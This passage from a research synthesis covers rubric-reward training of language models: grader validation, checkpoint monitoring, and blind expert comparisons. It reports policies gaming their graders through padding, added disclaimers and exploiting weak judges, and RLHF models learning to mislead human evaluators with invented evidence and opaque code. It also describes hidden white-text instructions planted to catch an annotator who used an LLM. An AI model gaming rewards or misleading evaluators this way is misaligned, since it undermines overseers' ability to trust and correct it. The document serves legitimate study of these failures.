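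High agreement on criteria didn't prevent undesirable behavior in the same study. A policy trained with the same rubrics and grader, but with one combined score for the whole solution, kept rewriting and rechecking its steps in 48.1% of its answers to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Training with separate scores for the steps reduced this to 26.5%.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report a much worse case in *PROBE*. They trained a model to play a customer and provoke a flight-booking assistant into breaking its company's rules. Code checked 16 of the 20 rules, and a language-model judge assessed the other four. Two authors later labeled 208 of the judge's cases and agreed almost perfectly with each other (kappa 0.985), but the judge matched them on only 39.6% of the cases (kappa 0.084).

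One of the four rules required the assistant to get explicit confirmation before changing a booking. During GRPO training, the judge's count of violations of this rule rose from 133 to 302 across checkpoints, but a fixed programmatic check confirmed none of them. From the judge's counts alone, the policy would have appeared to be getting better at finding violations.

This doesn't show that training broke a good grader, because the judge had never passed a check against human judgment. Mishra and colleagues had tested only whether its answers were consistent. Xie and colleagues' much better grader was also consistent, repeating its verdicts at a rate of 0.983.

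### Regrading between expert checks

Physicians can't label responses every 25 steps, so developers need cheaper signals of when an expert check is urgent. The most direct is to have a stronger model regrade responses from each checkpoint. In Yang and colleagues' runs, Claude cost 20 times as much per grading as the training grader. If training uses 64 prompts per step with sixteen responses each, the training grader does 20,480 gradings every 20 steps. Regrading 300 responses with a judge 20 times as expensive would cost as much as 6,000 of those gradings, adding about 29% to the grading cost.

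The stronger judge should grade the same saved responses as the training grader. An experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch illustrates why. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash grading expert-written criteria, and tested it on 81 validation prompts. By Gemini's scores, the policy improved from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25. They then had GPT-5.4-mini grade new responses from the starting model and the step-25 checkpoint:

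| Judge | Starting model | Step 25 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (training grader) | 0.756 | 0.795 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, on new responses | 0.772 | 0.795 | 0.023 |

The gain might be smaller because the policy had partly adapted to Gemini, or because the new responses differed by chance. The second gain isn't statistically significant either (*p* = 0.24), so Rao and Callison-Burch call the check inconclusive. Regrading the original responses would have removed one source of uncertainty at no extra cost.

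A regrader also needs to make different mistakes from the training grader, because a shared weakness can hide a problem. In Bhatnagar's image comparison, a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from a generator before reinforcement learning, and people compared its picks with single images from the same generator afterward. People judged the trained model's images correct 5.5 percentage points more often. An automatic judge of the same kind as the picker showed no gap, because it accepted more of the picker's mistakes. With a judge of the same kind as the training reward, the gap was almost twice as large as with people.

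An agent can also read training outputs and look for suspicious habits. In the planted-bias study by Wang and colleagues, an auditing agent that couldn't see the judge flagged all six exploited runs, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards. Six out of six is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%, and a habit that earns a large planted bonus may be easier to notice than a natural exploit.

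### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no outside grader, the self-internalization gap, which measures how closely the policy's ordinary behavior resembles what it would do if it could read the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives every prompt with the rubric in its instructions and writes *K* responses. The developer then calculates how likely the same policy finds each response with the rubric and without it. Write ℓ for the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), with "cond" when the policy sees the rubric and "prompt" when it sees only the question. For *N* prompts and responses *o*, the gap at checkpoint *t* is

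$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij})-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts and ten responses to each. If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, which means the rubric makes each token about 1.35 times as likely on geometric average. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric.

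The responses written with the rubric are a useful target because the panel scores them much higher. In medicine, even the untrained policy earned 0.75 from the panel when it could read the rubric, while its responses without the rubric never exceeded 0.38 in the run with GPT-4o-mini. The responses written with the rubric also stayed good throughout that run. If the policy learns empty phrases that only a weak grader credits, it presumably stops moving towards this target, and the gap stops closing.

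In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward over training was between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, then leveled off or widened again. That point was always within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was closest to zero gave up at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping at the highest training reward.

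The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, but 100 steps is a fifth of a run, and the comparison was with the panel, not with experts. A developer needs the policy's log-probabilities to calculate the gap. The developer also has to save every checkpoint, because a peak is recognizable only after training has passed it.

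The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the policy kept moving towards its rubric-guided behavior, yet judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained policy's responses on most prompts. Experts still need to judge the outputs, though the gap can help decide when to consult them.

### When agreement falls

The grader's agreement with experts can fall because the policy is exploiting the grader, or because it is writing more borderline responses, on which physicians also disagree. To help distinguish these causes, two experts should label part of the sample from each checkpoint. If their agreement with each other falls as much as the grader's agreement with them, the criterion may be unclear, and replacing the grader won't help much. If the experts still agree with each other but reject what the grader credits, the grader is the more likely cause.

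Before seeing any results, the developer should decide what will stop the run. One possible rule is to pause when experts reject new credits at a rate significantly above the control rate, then confirm the result on a fresh sample. Confirming matters because ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. A fall in the stronger judge's score at several checkpoints in a row could also trigger an expert check, but would not stop the run by itself.

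Once the experts confirm a problem, further training with the same grader would reinforce it. The developer can return to an earlier checkpoint with a better policy, but training from there with the same grader will probably lead to the same exploit, and that checkpoint may already contain some of it. If the earlier policy is good enough, the developer can stop there. Otherwise, the developer needs to change the grader or the faulty criteria before resuming training.

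Mishra and colleagues replaced their judge with programmatic checks for all four rules and rescored every method. The best trained policies had seemed to expose violations of 60% of the rules. The new checks lowered that figure to 55% and didn't change any rankings. They acknowledge that the new checks may miss violations that depend on meaning, and code can't replace judgment on most medical criteria.

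A new grader needs the full validation again, on both ordinary responses and those the previous grader scored wrongly. Those failures are useful test cases, but if the developer chose the new grader because it scores them correctly, it is certain to pass. It therefore needs a test on failures that played no part in choosing it. The developer also needs to check further checkpoints once training resumes, because training may produce responses that exploit different weaknesses.

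### When the check becomes a target

Repeatedly using a signal to choose checkpoints, graders or training settings also selects for errors in that signal, some of which are due to chance. Rao and Callison-Burch monitored ten checkpoints on their 81 validation prompts, reported the best one and measured its gain on the same prompts. They had not set a stopping rule in advance, and the score later fell to 0.629.

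If most of the variation between prompts is noise, the published figures imply a sampling error of roughly 0.012 for each checkpoint's average. With that much error, the best of the nine later checkpoints would look about 0.018 better than the starting model by chance, even if none of them were really better. That is nearly half of the reported gain. Every checkpoint from step 15 to step 35 scored above the starting model, so the improvement probably wasn't all luck, but its size is uncertain.

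Choosing a checkpoint by its judge score can also cause overoptimization, which more prompts won't remove. If a stronger judge overrates confident responses, choosing the checkpoint it scores highest favors confident policies. The judge's errors therefore affect which policy the developer keeps, even though the judge never supplies a reward. The harm is usually smaller than in training, because choosing among ten checkpoints applies far less optimization pressure than thousands of training updates. It grows if the developer uses the same judge to compare dozens of runs.

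Fixing the selection rule in advance limits the developer's freedom to pick a flattering result. *InfoMem* (2026), which trains agents to handle long documents, checked the policy every two steps on separate validation data and chose the earlier checkpoint in a tie, a rule set before comparing methods on the benchmarks. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a study of models that write weather reports, uses the final checkpoint instead of the best one in its main comparisons. This avoids selecting checkpoints for high scores that occurred by chance, but it would be a poor way to choose a policy for use after a run like Yang and colleagues', where quality had already declined.

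Reusing expert labels can make them a less reliable test of the grader. If a developer uses physicians' verdicts on 300 prompts to choose a checkpoint, repair criteria and replace the grader, good agreement with the physicians on those prompts no longer shows how the grader will do on other prompts. The developer should keep a separate set of prompts for a single expert check of the chosen policy and grader. If the result leads to further changes, the next final check needs new prompts.

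## Blind comparison of policies trained with and without rubric rewards

Experts have to directly compare responses from policies trained with and without rubric rewards to determine whether those rewards made the responses better. Expert labels on single verdicts can only show that the grader applied the rubric correctly to a trained policy's responses.

The comparison tests the grader, the rubric and the training together. If experts prefer the policy trained with rubric rewards, the gains outweighed the grader's errors and the rubric's omissions. If they don't, the result alone doesn't identify the cause, but scoring the same responses against the rubric with a strong reference grader can narrow it down. If the reference grader doesn't score the rubric-trained policy higher either, the training grader's errors are a likely cause. If it does, the rubric probably leaves out something the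 experts care about.

The experts shouldn't see the rubric, because they would tend to judge by it and overlook faults it doesn't mention, such as the advice against further blood tests in the bicarbonate example.

The experts should not know which model wrote which response, since they may expect the policy trained with rubric rewards to be better. That policy's style may still reveal its responses, so after making all their other judgments, the experts should guess which ones it wrote.

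### Designing the comparison

Comparing a trained policy with its starting model shows whether training helped, but not whether the rubric did, because training on the same prompts with a simpler reward might have worked just as well. To test the rubric, the developer needs a control policy that starts from the same model and trains on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but with a different reward, such as a single rating from 1 to 10 by the same grader model. The developer should choose both checkpoints before any expert sees a response, and show the two responses in each pair in random order.

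Suppose experts prefer the rubric-trained policy on 60% of 200 pairs. The 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/200), is about ±7 percentage points, so the true win rate is probably between 53% and 67%. With 200 pairs, a developer has about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. To have the same chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, the developer needs about 780 pairs.

Having several experts judge each pair shows how well they agree, but it adds less precision than extra pairs would. Three experts on each of 200 pairs give 600 judgments. If judgments of the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, those 600 are equivalent to about 375 independent judgments, and the margin of error is ±5 percentage points. One expert on each of 600 pairs would give ±4. Neither margin includes variation between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure.

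The developer also has to record response length. Suppose the two policies are equally good, but the one trained with rubric rewards writes the longer response in 80% of pairs, and experts choose the longer response 65% of the time. The rubric-trained policy then wins 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59% of comparisons. Splitting the pairs by which policy wrote the longer response would reveal the problem, because the rubric-trained policy would win 65% of the pairs where its response is longer and 35% of the rest. However, adjusting for length can hide real improvement, since a response may be longer because it contains something useful.

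### Machine-learning researchers judge research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues ran an expert comparison of this kind in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen3-30B to write a research plan for a stated goal. Language models extracted the goals, and ten criteria for each, from published papers. A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans. It credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines against faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless cost. A plan longer than 750 words lost a full point of reward.

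The judges were 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each of 100 goals, three of them compared two plans, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They saw the goal and the plans, which were labeled A and B and described only as AI-generated. They compared the plans on five qualities and gave each plan an overall score from 1 to 10. They saw the rubric only after that, with instructions not to change their earlier ratings.

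| Question | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The overall figure is a share of individual judgments, with a margin of ±5.3 points. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89. This is good evidence that training improved the plans, and the length limit makes it unlikely that experts were just favoring longer plans.

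The experts also gave low ratings for feasibility, a problem that the training grader, Qwen, had missed. As training went on, Qwen's scores for cost and effort efficiency rose, while scores from Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger model used to monitor training, fell, in line with the experts' ratings. Claude's overall rubric score also stopped tracking Qwen's after about step 120, and Goel and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 100. The 70% result therefore applies to a policy whose training was stopped early based on a stronger model's scores, and an unmonitored run might have done worse.

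Individual comparisons were much less reliable than the average. All three experts preferred the trained policy on 31 goals and the starting model on 2. If each expert had independently chosen the trained policy 70% of the time, all three would have preferred it on about 34 goals and the starting model on about 3. The experts therefore seem to have agreed that the trained policy was usually better but hardly agreed on which goals were exceptions, although tied scores may hide some agreement.

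This makes agreement between experts and models hard to interpret. Goel and colleagues compared the experts' majority choice with that of a jury of three models, none of which was the training grader:

| Judge | Agreement with expert majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

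If the experts' votes were independent, a judge that always chose the trained policy would have matched their majority about 78% of the time, more often than any of these models.

Agreement was even lower on individual criteria. The jury's majority matched the experts on 45% of criteria for the trained policy's plans, with a kappa of 0.14, because the models were far stricter. When the experts marked a criterion as met, the jury agreed only about a third of the time. Yet both the jury's rubric scores and the experts' preferences favored the trained policy. A jury that agrees poorly with experts on individual criteria can therefore still identify the better policy, particularly when one side is consistently stricter.

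The experts compared the trained policy only with its starting model. The closest thing to a control trained with a different reward comes from a test that used a smaller policy, with 4 billion parameters, and a jury of models instead of experts. The jury, which did not see the rubrics, preferred a policy trained with both goal-specific criteria and general guidelines to one trained with the guidelines alone in 63.4% of comparisons, but preferred it on feasibility in only 16.2%. The specific criteria seem to have improved the policy overall while encouraging complexity, but no expert checked this.

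During the pilot, Goel and colleagues caught an annotator using a language model to do the work. They then added instructions in white text to the guidelines, which a person wouldn't see but a model would read if someone pasted the document into it. One instruction asked for a particular phrase in the written justification. Without such a precaution, a study meant to measure expert preferences can partly measure those of a model instead.

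### Clinicians judge a medical agent

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated medical consultations of up to 60 messages. The reward came from a rubric covering six areas, including diagnosis, management and communication, with penalties for safety failures. Board-certified clinicians then compared the trained agent with its starting model on 97 cases, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained agent's overall performance in 87.6% of cases, its information gathering in 90.7% and its management plan in 75.3%.

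With 97 cases, the margin on the overall figure is about ±7 points, so chance can't explain the preference. The advantage was largest for completeness of information gathering, which the rubric rewarded directly. A more complete interview may also be longer, and the win rate alone doesn't show how much clinicians would value the extra questions if a patient had to answer them. As with the research plans, the comparison with the starting model shows that the whole training method worked, but not that a rubric was the best reward for it.

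Other medical studies have relied on model judges. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to evaluate all their trained policies, and *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports HealthBench-Hard scores assigned by GPT-4.1. The legal and writing studies described earlier don't provide the missing expert comparison either, because the lawyers in JudgmentBench didn't compare policies trained with different rewards and the creative-writing comparison used a model as its judge.

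### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the blind comparison with models as judges and got a much less favorable result. On 500 prompts, they compared the starting model with the final checkpoint of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two graders. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses both with and without the rubric.

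The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not. On 304 (70%) of the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie, they chose the trained policy with the rubric and switched to the starting model without it.

The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities, seeing every pair in both orders:

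| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges' instructions explain part of this result. The judges had to favor concise answers, count false claims, and score a short, fully accurate response above one that lists many items and gets several wrong. Average response length nearly tripled during training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, so these instructions put the trained policy at a disadvantage.

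Even the factual score depends on length. A response with one or two false claims should get about 5, and one with three or four should get about 3. If 5% of claims are false, a response with 20 claims contains one false claim and a response with 60 contains three, so the longer response scores about two points lower despite having the same error rate. The data fit this explanation fairly well. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints on the same prompt, responses that met more criteria about required content also contained more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was no higher (−0.01).

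I don't think this makes the result an artifact. Three false claims can do a patient more harm than one, whatever the length of the answer, and the responses also became less focused on the question. But the 78.4% depends on how much weight the judge gives to brevity. Physicians might weigh it differently, and none made this comparison, so we don't know whether they would also have preferred the starting model.

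### When the rubric leaves out the faults

Training with a more accurate grader made the decline in ratings smaller but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating without the rubric fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the training grader and by 0.95 points when GPT-OSS-120B was. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The science run with GPT-OSS-120B did best of the four, but its trained policy still won only 37.6% of comparisons.

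Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the remaining decline comes from what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts. Criteria that require the response to include some content carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. Nearly half of the total weight was on specific statements the response had to make.

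Training raised the weighted share of content criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and absence of faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Yet the judges without the rubric rated the trained responses slightly lower on safety, which suggests that many of the added warnings did little to help the patient.

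With these weights, adding text usually raises the policy's expected reward. Suppose an extra paragraph has a 30% chance of meeting another criterion worth 5 points and a 20% chance of introducing an error. If the rubric has one general accuracy criterion worth 1 point, the paragraph on average gains 1.5 points and loses at most 0.2, so even a grader that never makes a mistake would reward the policy for writing it.

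HealthBench offers a partial test of this explanation, because correctness and absence of faults carry 22.5% of the weight there. On HealthBench prompts, the judges preferred the trained policy when they had the rubric but the starting model when they didn't in 33% of decided cases, down from 70%. The overall rating also fell less, by 0.24 points. The explanation predicts both results, but the prompts also differ, and the policy's responses grew less on them. The policy also hadn't trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so the result doesn't show what would happen if it had.

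A direct test would train two policies with the same grader, one with the original rubrics and one with added criteria for errors and padding, and have experts compare their responses blind. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) comes closest. Its method compares responses during training to add new criteria, partly to catch errors the original rubric missed. This improved scores on general benchmarks by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. The gains support the idea that fixed rubrics omit important criteria, but they don't isolate the effect of penalizing faults because the new criteria also cover desirable qualities.

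The research-plan study may have avoided some of this damage because its grader checked every criterion for overlooked flaws and its plans had a length limit, while the medical runs had neither safeguard. This is only a plausible explanation, since the tasks differ and one study used experts where the other used models.

### Can a trained policy mislead the experts?

Experts can also mistakenly favor the trained policy, for example by preferring longer responses, as the lawyers in JudgmentBench may have done. A more serious risk is that training makes errors harder to find.

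Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models from before rubric rewards were common. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy on a reward meant to predict human approval. The models either answered a question about a long passage and argued for their answer, or wrote a program. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes for each program, without knowing whether the model had been through RLHF. They were paid more for correct judgments.

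| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from judgments on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained models wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and were harder to read. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being lazy.

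The programming reward resembles a very short rubric that a program can check perfectly. Wen and colleagues chose it to imitate how people judged programs in a pilot study. It correlated with human judgments at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two people's judgments, which is the usual standard of comparison. Optimizing it still produced programs that fooled human evaluators more often, because the reward and the evaluators both missed the harder test cases. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong outputs misled people far less.

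This experiment doesn't show that physicians would be fooled as easily. The readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, the programmers were college students, and all of them worked under tight time limits. But an expert who skims a fluent answer can be fooled in a similar way, and a rubric-trained policy could learn to exploit this if the grader has the same weakness.

Experts should catch more errors if they have more time and references to check against. After choosing between two responses, they can check the medical claims in each and record any errors separately from their preference. Planting errors in a few responses shows how many of them the experts miss. A policy that experts prefer more often may not be an improvement if it makes more serious errors.

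Comparing 200 pairs carefully takes 150 hours at the 45 minutes per pair that Goel and colleagues allowed. At the lawyers' median of 1.9 minutes, it takes just over six hours. A developer could collect quick judgments on all 200 pairs and have other experts spend 45 minutes on each of 40 randomly chosen ones, which adds 30 hours. Forty pairs are enough to detect only a large difference between quick and careful judgments. But if the trained policy wins 65% of those pairs on a quick reading and 40% after the experts have checked the claims, the developer can't use the quick win rate to justify releasing it.
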